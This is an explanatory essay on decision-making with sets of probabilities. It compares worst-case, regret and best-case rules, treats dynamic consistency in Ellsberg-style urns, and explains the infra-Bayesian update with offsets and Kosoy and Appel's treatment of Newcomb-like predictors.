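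The test doesn't detect every Predictor, however. If the traveller in Damascus has a coin that Death can't forecast, tossing it is a best reply to an appointment book that is equally likely to name either city. His choice therefore passes the test, even though Death's book depends on what travellers are disposed to do. A choice that fails even when a coin is available shows that the agent is relying on more than an adversary with fixed facts. Passing doesn't rule this out, and only something like a record of past travellers could settle the question.

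### A belief or a guarantee

Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter to behave as if nature wanted to maximize the experimenter's expected loss, since the experimenter doesn't know what nature has chosen. But he also wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" this loss.

The worst case should not be read as the agent's opinion about the urn. Without a coin, no opinion about the urn matches the values of both bets. With a coin, the values match an evenly mixed urn, which looks more like a belief. But the least favourable urn changes with the prizes, and a higher prize for black is no reason to think the urn contains fewer black balls. If black pays 1.5 and yellow still pays 1, the least favourable urn has four black balls and six yellow ones, because that mix makes the two bets equally good (1.5 × 0.4 = 1 × 0.6).

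The worst case makes more sense as a guarantee. If the true distribution is anywhere in the credal set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the worst-case value of its choice. For the coin plan this minimum is 0.5, and the agent can rely on it without any belief about which urn is real. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy accepts that an infra-Bayesian agent is "sort of pessimistic" and imagines itself in a zero-sum game, but adds that this makes it play optimally when it really is in one.

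Critics find such an agent paranoid. If all eleven urns are admissible and there is no coin, it prefers a sure payoff of 0.01 both to a bet on black and to a bet on yellow, although one of those bets must be worth at least 0.5. A person who reasoned this way about every uncertainty would turn down almost any venture.

The usual reply is that nature may choose only from the credal set. An agent who knows that the urn has at least three balls of each colour values both bets at 0.3 and refuses the 0.01. Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. A hypothesis might specify only that every digit in an even position is zero. Its credal set contains every distribution with that property. Nature can choose the digits in odd positions however it likes, but those in even positions must be zero, so the agent can bet on them with complete confidence.

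This answers the general charge well, but the difficulty now lies in choosing the set. A very wide set makes the agent timid, while a narrow one may leave out the true distribution, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Akita and Nakamura assume the agent partly controls the set. Their agent can rule out distributions by thinking harder or by deliberately taking a more hopeful view, and it weighs the higher values it gets from a smaller set against the mental effort of reaching it. That may describe people well, but an agent who drops a distribution only because it is unpleasant loses the guarantee that justified the rule.

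Kosoy's theory also limits the damage from extreme possibilities by combining worst cases with ordinary probabilities. The agent has a probability for each hypothesis h, and each hypothesis has its own credal set C(h). An act A is then worth

Σ P(h) × (lowest expected value of A over C(h))

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it faces an honest urn with at least three balls of each colour, and assigns 5% probability to the organiser running off with the money whatever the agent chooses. Betting on black is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and the sure payoff is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The dishonest organiser adds nothing to either figure, so this possibility doesn't affect the ranking. If the agent had put both possibilities into one credal set, every option would have a worst-case value of 0 and the rule could not rank them.

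Pessimism may also be accurate, because someone who offers a bet on an urn may have filled it and may profit if the other side loses. Against such an opponent, the worst case is a reasonable forecast as well as a basis for guarantees. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, question whether subjects in urn experiments think they face a one-person problem.

### Regret and the best case

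An agent with a credal set doesn't have to use the worst-case rule. One alternative is minimax regret. Under each distribution in the set, an option's regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the highest expected payoff available, and the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Another alternative is best-case choice, in which the agent picks the option whose highest expected payoff across the set is greatest.

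The three rules can disagree. Suppose the agent knows that at least three of the ten balls are black, and it has no coin:

| | Lowest expected payoff | Largest regret | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bet on yellow | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sure payoff | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule takes the sure payoff, while minimax regret bets on black. By taking the sure payoff, the agent could miss out on as much as 0.6, which happens when every ball is black. By betting on black, it could miss out on at most 0.4, which happens when only three are. Although minimax regret seems a sensible correction to excessive caution, it makes the choice depend on options the agent will never take. If the prize for yellow rises from 1 to 1.4, a bet on yellow is worth 0.98 when three balls are black, and the largest regret for betting on black rises to 0.68. The largest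 regret for the sure payoff is still 0.6, so the agent switches from black to the sure payoff, even though only the prize for yellow has changed.

Best-case choice also bets on black here. With the original urn, it would value a bet on black as if every ball were black and a bet on yellow as if every ball were yellow, as if a friendly nature filled the urn to suit the bet. Yet its choices always pass the fixed-fact test, even without a coin, because the chosen option has the highest payoff that any option has in any admissible urn. No other option can do better in the urn where it achieves that payoff. The drawback is that the rule guarantees no minimum payoff. An agent who bets on black because the urn might be entirely black has no guarantee of winning if it isn't.

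Neither alternative would lead to one-boxing if the agent held the contents of the box fixed.

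## Learning part of the facts: why unrealised possibilities still count

An agent who follows the worst-case rule can abandon a good plan just by learning something about the draw, even when no coin is involved. In a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, for example, one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the organiser announces "not yellow" and the agent bets on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is right. The agent knows these rules from the start.

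Write b for the share of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The share of yellow balls is then 2/3 − b. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

Value of planning to bet on black = b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

Value of planning to bet on red = 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, at worst 1/3

The black plan wins on black and on yellow, which together make up two thirds of every admissible urn. The red plan does badly if there is no yellow. The worst-case rule therefore chooses black.

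Then the organiser announces "not yellow". The usual way to take in such news is conditioning, which sets the probability of yellow to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Applied to every distribution in the credal set, it gives:

Chance of red = (1/3) / (1/3 + b), between 1/3 and 1

Chance of black = b / (1/3 + b), between 0 and 2/3

Red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing, so the agent bets on red. It had planned for this announcement but now rejects its plan, which is a failure of dynamic consistency.

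An agent who knew b would never reverse its preference, because it would prefer black both before and after the announcement if b were above 1/3, and red both times if b were below. The reversal happens because the worst case for the black bet changes. Before the draw, an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and the yellow prize makes up for the missing black balls. After conditioning, the yellow prize no longer counts, so the black bet is worthless if the urn has no black balls.

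Letting the agent toss a coin to choose its bet doesn't remove the problem. The black plan guarantees more than any plan that mixes the two bets, so before the draw the agent has no reason to plan on a coin toss. After conditioning, it prefers to toss a fair coin between red and black, which wins half the time for every b, so it still departs from its plan. The calculations below exclude coin tosses unless stated otherwise.

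### Before or after the announcement

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the reversal to two different games against a bookie who gains whatever the agent loses. The bookie picks a distribution from the credal set before the announcement in one game and after hearing it in the other. Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, independently took a broadly similar approach.

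Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, if there are finitely many possible observations, outcomes and actions. The agent's equilibrium strategy is the plan the worst-case rule selects in advance if the bookie picks first, and whatever the rule selects after conditioning if the bookie picks after the announcement. In the urn, a bookie who picks first and leaves out the black balls has to put in yellow ones, which win the agent a prize. Waiting until yellow is ruled out lets the bookie leave out the black balls without giving the agent that chance to win.

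On this account, the agent is inconsistent only if it switches games halfway. If it knows which game it is playing, it can follow the same strategy before and after the announcement. A physical urn is filled before anyone draws from it, so the game in which the bookie picks first is the better description. An agent who conditions and then bets on red protects itself against an opponent who can refill the urn after the draw. The bookie, like adversarial nature, is only a metaphor, but the two games show which worst case the agent is preparing for.

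Learning can make the agent worse off when the bookie learns the same information. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent must guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1. It knows that the number is 1 with probability 2/3, and before guessing it sees a signal whose connection with the number is completely unknown. In advance, the best plan is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either signal, conditioning allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the number is 1. The agent then guesses at random and is wrong half the time. It knows before seeing the signal that it will end up guessing this way.

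The agent could avoid that loss by ignoring the signal, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring information is optimal in a class of such problems. It does not always work, as their version of the Monty Hall problem shows. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door that he knows hides a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door for a small fee. Nobody knows how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. The best plan in advance is to switch every time, which finds the car two times out of three however the host chooses. But a contestant who ignores the opened door would keep the original one to save the fee, and one who conditions on it would switch slightly less than half the time.

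### Admissible sets that prevent the reversal

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described a condition on credal sets, called rectangularity, under which conditioning never gives a reason to abandon a plan made beforehand. When there is one announcement, a distribution can be built by taking the probabilities of the possible announcements from one distribution in the set and the probabilities that apply after each possible announcement from any others. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution built this way. Nature then gains nothing by waiting for the announcement, because the set already allows it to choose separately for each possible one.

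Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, every choice that is best after conditioning was also best in advance. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every possible observation positive probability. Epstein and Schneider had shown that a dynamically consistent agent of this kind can always be described as using the worst-case rule with a rectangular set.

The urn's credal set fails the test. An urn with no yellow balls makes "not yellow" certain, and an urn with no black balls makes red certain once the agent has heard "not yellow". Combining the first urn's probability of "not yellow" with the second's probability of red given "not yellow" produces an urn that contains only red balls. The reverse combination produces one that is only one ninth red. If the agent adds all such urns to its credal set, it becomes consistent, because it now prefers the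 red plan in advance as well (red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0). But it has given up the one thing it knew about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Making the set rectangular by removing urns is no better than adding them. The share of red equals the chance of "not yellow" multiplied by the chance of red given "not yellow". If that product has to be 1/3 in every combination, neither factor can vary, so only one urn is left in the set and the uncertainty about the other colours is lost.

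The condition is even harder to meet when several people receive different information. *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games* (Ellis, 2018) considers players who each learn something private, start with the same preferences up to differences in taste, and regard every combination of private facts as possible. Under the worst-case rule, their common credal set has to be rectangular for every player's information at once. Ellis proves that the set then contains only one distribution over what the players privately know. The players can still have Knightian uncertainty about other matters, but not about one another's private information.

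Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the agent reversed a plan at all. Hill's example is an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. She knows that the chance of a regular result is one third, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad. Her choices have the same structure as bets on the urn, with a bad result in place of yellow. Critics treat her advance preference as a plan for what to do if she learns that the result isn't bad. But she may have thought that the company would report something else, such as whether the result was good, or would report nothing. In that case, her advance preference was not a plan for this news alone.

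The same defence applies to the urn if the agent thought that the organiser might stay silent. Its preference for black in advance would match the choice it would make after silence, and a bet on red after "not yellow" would not contradict any plan. But Hill also proves that an agent who expects exactly the announcements in the theorist's diagram, and is dynamically consistent about them, must have what amounts to a rectangular credal set. The agent in the urn example knows from the start what the organiser will announce. Hill would have to conclude that this agent, if consistent, could not have had this credal set, and so would face the same choice between discarding the known third and discarding the uncertainty.

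### Foreseeing the reversal

An agent that doesn't expect to change its mind can lose money for certain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe a choice that, for this urn, amounts to either settling on the red plan for free or paying a small fee to keep the black bet available. The black plan looks worth 2/3 minus the fee, so the agent pays. On hearing "not yellow", it bets on red anyway. Whatever the ball's colour, the agent ends up with less than if it had taken the red plan for free.

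The agent can protect itself by treating its later choice as a fact about the world. Economists call this consistent planning. The agent predicts what it will do at each later point and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, illustrates it with a safe option. Suppose that before the draw the agent can exchange its coming bet for a fixed payment of 1/2 if the ball is not yellow, while keeping the yellow prize. The safe option is worth

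0.5 × (1/3 + b) + (2/3 − b) = 5/6 − b/2, at worst 1/2

The black plan would guarantee 2/3, but the agent knows it won't follow that plan. It therefore compares the safe option with the red plan, which guarantees 1/3, and takes the safe option. By looking ahead, the agent avoids paying for a bet it will never make, but its guarantee is still 1/6 lower than if it had been able to stick to black.

Siniscalchi shows that an agent's advance preferences over whole decision trees fully characterise consistent planning, so there is no need to picture it as a game between a person's successive selves, as earlier writers usually did. For example, an agent that would like to be bound to the black bet, but sees no value in having it available alongside the red one, reveals that it expects to choose red.

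Consistent planning also leads the agent to avoid information. If it could bet on "black or yellow" without hearing the announcement, it would have its 2/3. If it hears the announcement, it will bet on red and can count on only 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this should embarrass anyone who calls the agent rational, just as refusing free data should embarrass a statistician.

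Siniscalchi replies that the refusal is easy to explain if we consider preferences over decision trees instead of single acts. Turning down the information also prevents the agent from switching to red later, and anyone who expects to choose badly later has a reason to want that. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. The smoker can't reason away a bodily craving, whereas the agent's way of handling uncertainty is a model it built for itself and can change. This objection is strong if the agent conditions only out of habit. It also suggests that the agent should look for a different way to update.

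### Updating to fit the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the agent update its beliefs in whatever way keeps the original plan optimal. With the worst-case rule, the agent can discard the distributions that would cause a reversal and condition the rest. Al-Najjar and Weinstein work this out for an urn like this one. If the agent drops every urn with less than one sixth black, then on hearing "not yellow" the chance of black is at least

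(1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3

which equals the worst case for red. The two bets tie, and the agent may carry on with black. (If it could also toss a coin, it would have to drop every urn with less than a third black.)

The drawback is that the agent's beliefs about the urn now depend on the prizes. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan in advance is to bet on red. Conditioning on "not yellow" doesn't change that plan, so the agent rules out none of the urns it considered possible. If yellow pays 1, the agent learns the same fact about the same urn but concludes that at least a sixth of the balls are black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

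A sunk cost sharpens the objection. Suppose the agent has to buy the yellow prize before the draw. With the prize, the black plan guarantees 2/3 minus the price. Without it, the best plan is red, which guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore buys the prize at any price below 1/3. At 0.30 it buys the prize and bets on black after hearing "not yellow", whereas at 0.35 it doesn't buy and bets on red. After the announcement, the two situations differ only in money already spent or saved, and introductory economics courses teach students to ignore such costs.

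This objection applies to any agent who keeps to the plan, however it updates its beliefs, because the plans differ. An agent who wants to keep the worst-case rule, dynamic consistency and the original credal set has to let the yellow prize influence its bet even after yellow has been ruled out, but it can do this without pretending to know more about the urn.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps every distribution in the credal set but changes what the agent stores about each one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update in a form simple enough to apply by hand. The agent attaches to each distribution a number called an offset, which starts at zero. When an observation excludes some outcomes, the agent does two things:

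- It removes the excluded outcomes and leaves the remaining probabilities as they are, without dividing by their total.
- It adds to the offset what it would have earned, on average, from the excluded outcomes. For each one, this is its probability multiplied by its payoff.

An option's value under that distribution is then

Σ P(S) × u(A, S) + offset

where the sum runs over the states that are still possible. As before, the agent takes the lowest value across the credal set.

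In the urn, the distribution with a share b of black balls gives red a probability of 1/3, black b and yellow 2/3 − b. On hearing "not yellow", the agent keeps 1/3 for red and b for black. These add up to 1/3 + b, which is usually less than 1. The yellow outcome would have paid 1 with probability 2/3 − b, so the offset becomes 2/3 − b. The bets are now worth:

Betting on black = b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

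Betting on red = 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, at worst 1/3

These are the values the two plans had before the draw, so the agent still prefers black.

| Share of black | Red, after conditioning | Black, after conditioning | Red, with offset | Black, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

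The rule needs both the undivided probabilities and the offset. If the agent keeps the undivided probabilities but leaves out the offset, red is worth 1/3 in every urn and black is worth b, which may be 0, so the preference reverses again. The undivided probabilities matter because they record how likely the announcement was under each distribution. "Not yellow" was only 33% likely for an urn with no black balls, but certain for an urn with no yellow balls. Conditioning erases this difference by scaling both probabilities to 1, which triples the black bet's loss in the first urn and leaves the second urn unchanged.

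The method works beyond this example because an average can be split into parts. Under any one distribution, a plan's value before the observation is the part it earns in the branch the agent later observes plus the part it earns in the branches the observation excludes. The update only moves the second part into the offset, so the plan's value under that distribution is the same afterwards. The lowest value across the distributions therefore stays the same too, and so does the ranking of plans that agree about the excluded branches. In the urn example, the agent has no decision to make if the ball is yellow. If it had one, the offset would depend on what it would have done there.

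Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the values so that a sure payoff of 0 in the remaining branch is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. The ranking doesn't change, because every option gets the same shift and the same positive scale. In the urn example this step changes nothing, because a sure 0 after "not yellow" is worth only the offset, whose lowest value is 0, and a sure 1 is worth 1/3 + b + (2/3 − b) = 1.

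Aryal and colleagues point out that, apart from this rescaling, the update turns straight lines into straight lines, so a computer can store just the extreme points of the credal set. For the urn, it stores two records. One has 1/3 for red, 0 for black and an offset of 2/3. The other has 1/3 for red, 2/3 for black and an offset of 0. The agent needs only these two records to evaluate either bet.

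### Credit for a branch that did not happen

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost objection still applies. An infra-Bayesian agent bets on black if it bought the yellow prize for 0.30, but if it refused to buy the prize for 0.35, its offset is zero and it bets on red. Unlike an agent who discards urns, it has the same view of the urn in both cases. All mixes of black and yellow remain admissible, and only the record of what yellow would have paid differs.

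Whether that record should matter depends on what the agent wants a guarantee about. Suppose there are 900 rounds and the colours come up exactly in proportion to the urn. If the urn has no black balls, an agent that always bets on black hears "not yellow" 300 times and loses those rounds, but wins the 600 yellow ones. If the urn has no yellow balls, the same agent hears "not yellow" every time and still wins 600 rounds, as it does with every other admissible urn. An agent that always bets on red wins all 900 rounds if there are no black balls, but only 300 if there are no yellow balls.

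The black plan guarantees a win in two thirds of all rounds, but it doesn't guarantee a win in any of the rounds where the agent has to bet. An agent who conditions seeks a guarantee about those rounds alone. Both kinds of guarantee are genuine. Someone who will play only once and has already heard "not yellow" may reasonably ask why the yellow rounds should count.

The same doubt arises about updateless choice, which has an agent pay in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. In both cases the agent counts what it would have gained in a branch that it knows didn't happen, but for different reasons. In counterfactual mugging, a Predictor forecasts the agent's answer on tails, and that forecast affects what the agent receives on heads. In the urn case, no one forecasts anything, and the bet after "not yellow" has no effect on the yellow prize. The prize matters only because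 the same unknown number b determines how often yellow and black each win.

With a single distribution, that connection does not affect the choice, because the offset adds the same amount to both bets. Aryal and colleagues confirm that the infra-Bayesian update then reduces to ordinary conditioning. With a credal set, the offset is large in some urns and small in others, so it can change which urn is the worst case for each bet. A single distribution could still produce the same bet, in line with Bade's result about consistent agents. For example, someone certain that half the balls are black would also bet on black, before and after the announcement, whatever yellow paid. But the infra-Bayesian agent switches to red when the yellow prize disappears, so the single distribution that matches its behaviour changes with the prizes.

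## Using a worst-case opponent to represent a predictor

Offsets alone do not let the worst-case rule represent a Predictor. Nature still chooses among fixed facts, and two-boxing does better than one-boxing for any fixed box contents. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem by changing the values of some combinations of act and fact.

### Writing the forecast into the environment

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, normally describes the world as an environment. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. These probabilities depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its policy. Kosoy points out on AXRP that "the Predictor will foresee what I do" is not a hypothesis of this kind. The agent can only suppose that the Predictor has made some particular forecast,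 without knowing which.

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace the one environment that depends on the agent's policy with a set of environments that don't:

1. For each policy the agent could follow, write down an environment in which the Predictor forecast that policy and arranged the facts accordingly.
2. Add a rule to each environment that sends the agent to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of unlimited value, as soon as it acts against the forecast written in.
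3. Assign no probabilities to these environments, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Newcomb's problem has two policies, so it needs two environments. The opaque box is full in one and empty in the other.

| | "One box" written in | "Both boxes" written in | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

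Nature minimises the agent's payoff, so it avoids any environment that leads to Nirvana. It has to pick the environment with the full box against a one-boxer and the one with the empty box against a two-boxer, so it picks the true forecast in each case. The agent takes one box because one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000, while two-boxing guarantees $1,000.

The dominance argument relied on the two entries that Nirvana has replaced, which were $0 for a one-boxer facing an empty box and $1,001,000 for a two-boxer facing a full one. With Nirvana in both places, neither row is better in every column.

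The construction works only if nature chooses after the agent has settled on a policy. If nature had to commit to a forecast first, the agent could do the opposite and reach Nirvana. Letting nature move second misrepresented the urn example, where someone had already filled the urn, but here it represents the Predictor's actual knowledge of the agent's policy.

The same method covers a Predictor who makes mistakes. Suppose each environment contains the policy that the Predictor studied, and the Predictor misreads it 5% of the time. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 in the environment that matches it, and two-boxing is worth $51,000 in its own, the same values as under EDT. Nirvana still follows only when the agent departs from the environment's policy, so the Predictor's errors don't trigger it.

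### Counterfactual mugging, before and after the coin lands

Counterfactual mugging, with its request for $100 on tails and its possible $10,000 on heads, also has two policies and two environments:

| Agent's policy | Forecast written in | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay | Refuse | $0 | Nirvana | Unlimited |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | Nirvana | Unlimited |
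| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A false forecast is revealed only if the coin lands tails, but a 50% chance of an unlimited reward still has unlimited expected value. Nature therefore picks the true forecast again, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

Nirvana alone would not keep the agent to this plan once it has seen tails. If the agent conditions both environments on tails, the $10,000 disappears from the calculation. Paying is then worth −$100 in the environment that forecast it, refusing is worth $0 in the other, and the agent refuses. The update with offsets prevents this. On tails, each environment keeps its probability of one half for what the agent has seen, and its offset records what the agent would have earned on heads. The offset is $5,000 where the forecast was "pay" and $0 where it was "refuse". So:

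Paying, with "pay" written in = 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

Refusing, with "refuse" written in = 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0

The other two combinations still lead to Nirvana, so the agent pays. Nirvana makes the forecast match the agent's answer, and the offset preserves the forecast's value in the heads case.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies a related construction to XOR blackmail, with a 1% chance of termites. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay, but the environment has "refuse" fixed as the forecast. The letter then arrives only when there are termites, so the agent has a 1% chance of contradicting the forecast, which is enough to make nature avoid this environment. When the forecast is correct, refusing has a lower expected loss than paying, so the agent refuses, which is also the updateless choice.

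### Coins as part of the environment

An agent that could toss a private coin would break the construction. If it took one box on heads and both on tails, it would have an even chance of contradicting either forecast, so it would expect Nirvana whatever nature picked. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. To randomise, an agent has to use a device in its environment, and its policy is then to use the device and act on the result. The Predictor can forecast this policy correctly without knowing what the device will produce.

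Treating coins this way also lets a hypothesis specify how good they are, such as whether a device is biased or whether a Predictor can read its output. In Damascus, if the traveller stays or flees, nature must write in the city where he ends up, and he dies. If he uses the merchant's coin, nature must write in "uses the coin", but Death still has to wait in one of the two cities. Whichever city that is, the coin gives the traveller an even chance of survival, so he buys it.

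Newcomb's problem needs a third environment if the agent can decide by tossing a coin. The Predictor might, as in Nozick's version, leave the opaque box empty when it predicts a coin toss. Tossing a fair coin to decide between one box and both then has an expected value of $500, and one-boxing remains the best policy.

### From environments to belief functions

The set of environments contains more detail than the agent needs. Suppose that in one environment a lamp stays off whatever the agent does, and in another it always lights. In a third, the lamp lights only if the agent presses a button. The third environment behaves like the second if the agent presses the button and like the first if it doesn't, so adding it can't change the worst case for any policy.

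Kosoy and Appel remove this redundancy with a belief function, which assigns to each policy a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome here is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. If Θ is the belief function and Θ(π) is the set it assigns to policy π, then the value of the policy is

V(π) = min over P in Θ(π) of Σ P(h) × u(h)

The sum is over the possible histories h. In the full theory, each member of the set can also include an offset, and its probabilities need not add up to 1, for example after an update.

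A set of environments produces a belief function when the agent tries each policy in each environment and collects the resulting distributions. After that, it can drop every distribution that gives Nirvana any probability, because nature would never choose one. For the two worked cases this leaves:

| Policy | Distributions in its set |
|---|---|
| Take one box | Certainly $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Certainly $1,000 |
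| Pay in counterfactual mugging | $10,000 or −$100, with equal chances |
| Refuse in counterfactual mugging | Certainly $0 |

Each set has one member, so nature has nothing to choose. In the stallholder's problem, by contrast, the range of possible chances of rain is the same for every load, and the sets differ only because umbrellas and sunhats earn different amounts in the same weather. In Newcomb's problem, no single set of box contents could produce both of the sets in the table. The belief function itself now includes the dependence on the policy, so the agent doesn't need Nirvana to calculate anything.

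Kosoy and Appel also show how to go back from a belief function to environments by adding Nirvana in the right places. This works for ordinary environments if every false forecast has some chance of being exposed, but some problems with a Predictor do not meet this condition.

### Forecasts of the distant future

A belief function must meet nine conditions, most of them technical, before Kosoy and Appel call it a hypothesis. One is that, for every policy the agent might follow, nature can choose at least one distribution with no chance of Nirvana. Without this condition, an agent might ignore everything else to pursue a reward it will never receive.

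Another condition is continuity, which means that changes of policy in the far future have little effect now. Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two policies as γ^t, where t is the first time at which they act differently and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, two policies that first differ at step 1,000 are only about 0.00004 apart. Continuity requires that when two policies are close, every distribution in one policy's set, except those with any chance of Nirvana, is close to some distribution in the other's.

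Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the Predictor fills the box in each round only if it forecasts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds. Continuity allows this, because changing the agent's choice in round 1,000,000 leaves the boxes unchanged until about round 999,900. The Predictor may even examine the agent's whole future, provided that very distant rounds have very little influence on the current box.

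Continuity rules out a Predictor that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box forever. An agent that one-boxes for a billion rounds and then takes both boxes once has almost the same policy as an agent that always one-boxes, but the first finds today's box empty and the second finds it full. This would still be true if the first agent waited another billion rounds before taking both boxes.

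The condition ensures that a best policy exists. Without it, a Predictor might pay slightly more today the later it expects the agent to first take both boxes, approaching but never reaching $1,000,000, and pay nothing if it expects the agent never to take both. An agent that plans to take both boxes in some round would then always do better by planning to wait one more round, so no policy is best. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* avoids this problem by dividing play into episodes of fixed length, with a separate forecast for each.

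### Two theorems

Kosoy and Appel prove that their agent is dynamically consistent for any hypothesis, any utility function and any history h that the agent might observe. Two plans may differ only in what the agent does after h. If the updated agent values the first plan's continuation at least as highly as the second's, then the first plan was also at least as good in advance. The same holds for strict preferences.

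The theorem makes two assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- The agent must know what it would have done in the branches that h excludes, because it needs this to calculate the offsets. Kosoy and Appel treat complete knowledge of this kind as a theoretical ideal that real agents won't reach.
- What happens after h must make some difference to the agent's guaranteed value, or the final rescaling step would involve dividing by zero.

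Their other theorem connects the theory with updateless choice. It starts from a set of environments that do respond to the agent's whole policy, with a Predictor or without one. Each must satisfy a version of the continuity condition, and they must all share one timetable, so that a change of policy after a given date has a negligible effect on the present in all of them. Any finite set of continuous environments has such a timetable. Kosoy and Appel prove that a belief function can always represent the set. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, each policy then has the value

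min over e of (expected utility of π in environment e, when e responds to π)

If the set contains only one environment, there is nothing to minimise over, so the agent chooses exactly as an updateless agent would. If the set contains several, the agent follows a worst-case version of updateless choice. Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging has no idea whether the prize on heads is $10,000 or $50. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 with the larger prize and −$25 with the smaller, so the agent refuses. If the smaller prize were $150, paying would be worth at least $25 and the agent would pay.

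Both theorems concern an agent that already has a correct description of its problem. They don't cover how the agent could learn that description from experience.

### Comparison with EDT and updateless choice

In Newcomb's problem, this approach gives the same result as EDT with the impossible cases removed. An evidentialist who assigns zero probability to a false forecast also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. This raises the question of what the set of environments and the imaginary reward add.

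The offsets make no difference in that problem alone, and EDT and infra-Bayesian agents choose differently only after they have observed something. An EDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and pays in XOR blackmail. The infra-Bayesian agent does the opposite in both cases, because its offsets still include the branches that EDT has discarded.

Another objection is that updateless choice already gives these answers without a worst-case opponent. On AXRP, Kosoy says that updateless choice had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. That is a strong claim, since McAllister had written down a formula for it in 2011. But the formula requires the probability of each history if the agent implements a given policy, and it doesn't specify how an agent would get those probabilities. Kosoy and Appel construct the dependence on policy from environments that respond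 only to actions, the kind of hypothesis that learning algorithms already use. They also provide a way to update that leads to the same choices as the original plan. These are better reasons to want the theory than its answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Whether the worst case is necessary

An agent could also use a best-case rule with a penalty for misprediction. Replace Nirvana with an unlimited loss, and let a friendly nature pick the environment that is best for the agent's policy. It will avoid false forecasts for the opposite reason:

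| | "One box" written in | "Both boxes" written in | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Unlimited loss | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Unlimited loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy accepts that this gives the same behaviour, so the agent does not need to be pessimistic to take one box. Its rule only has to ignore the imaginary outcome, as a worst-case rule ignores a reward and a best-case rule ignores a penalty. With a worst-case rule and a penalty, both policies would have a worst case of unlimited loss, and the agent could not choose between them.

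Rules between the two extremes work poorly. If an agent gave each environment some positive probability and averaged over them, every policy's average would include Nirvana, so all policies would tie. Minimax regret also fails. The agent could have reached Nirvana in any environment by defying the forecast, so an agent whom the Predictor forecast correctly always has unlimited regret.

Kosoy prefers the worst-case rule because it guarantees that, if the true environment fits one of the hypotheses the agent can learn, a sufficiently patient agent will in the long run get at least the value guaranteed under that hypothesis. The best-case rule gives no comparable guarantee. The difference matters when the agent is uncertain about something besides the forecast. Suppose it can't tell whether the notes in the opaque box are genuine, and someone offers it $400,000 to walk away. An agent using the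 worst-case rule takes the money. Under the best-case rule, it assumes the notes are worth a million dollars and declines the offer, with no assurance of getting anything.

### Replacing the reward with a contradiction

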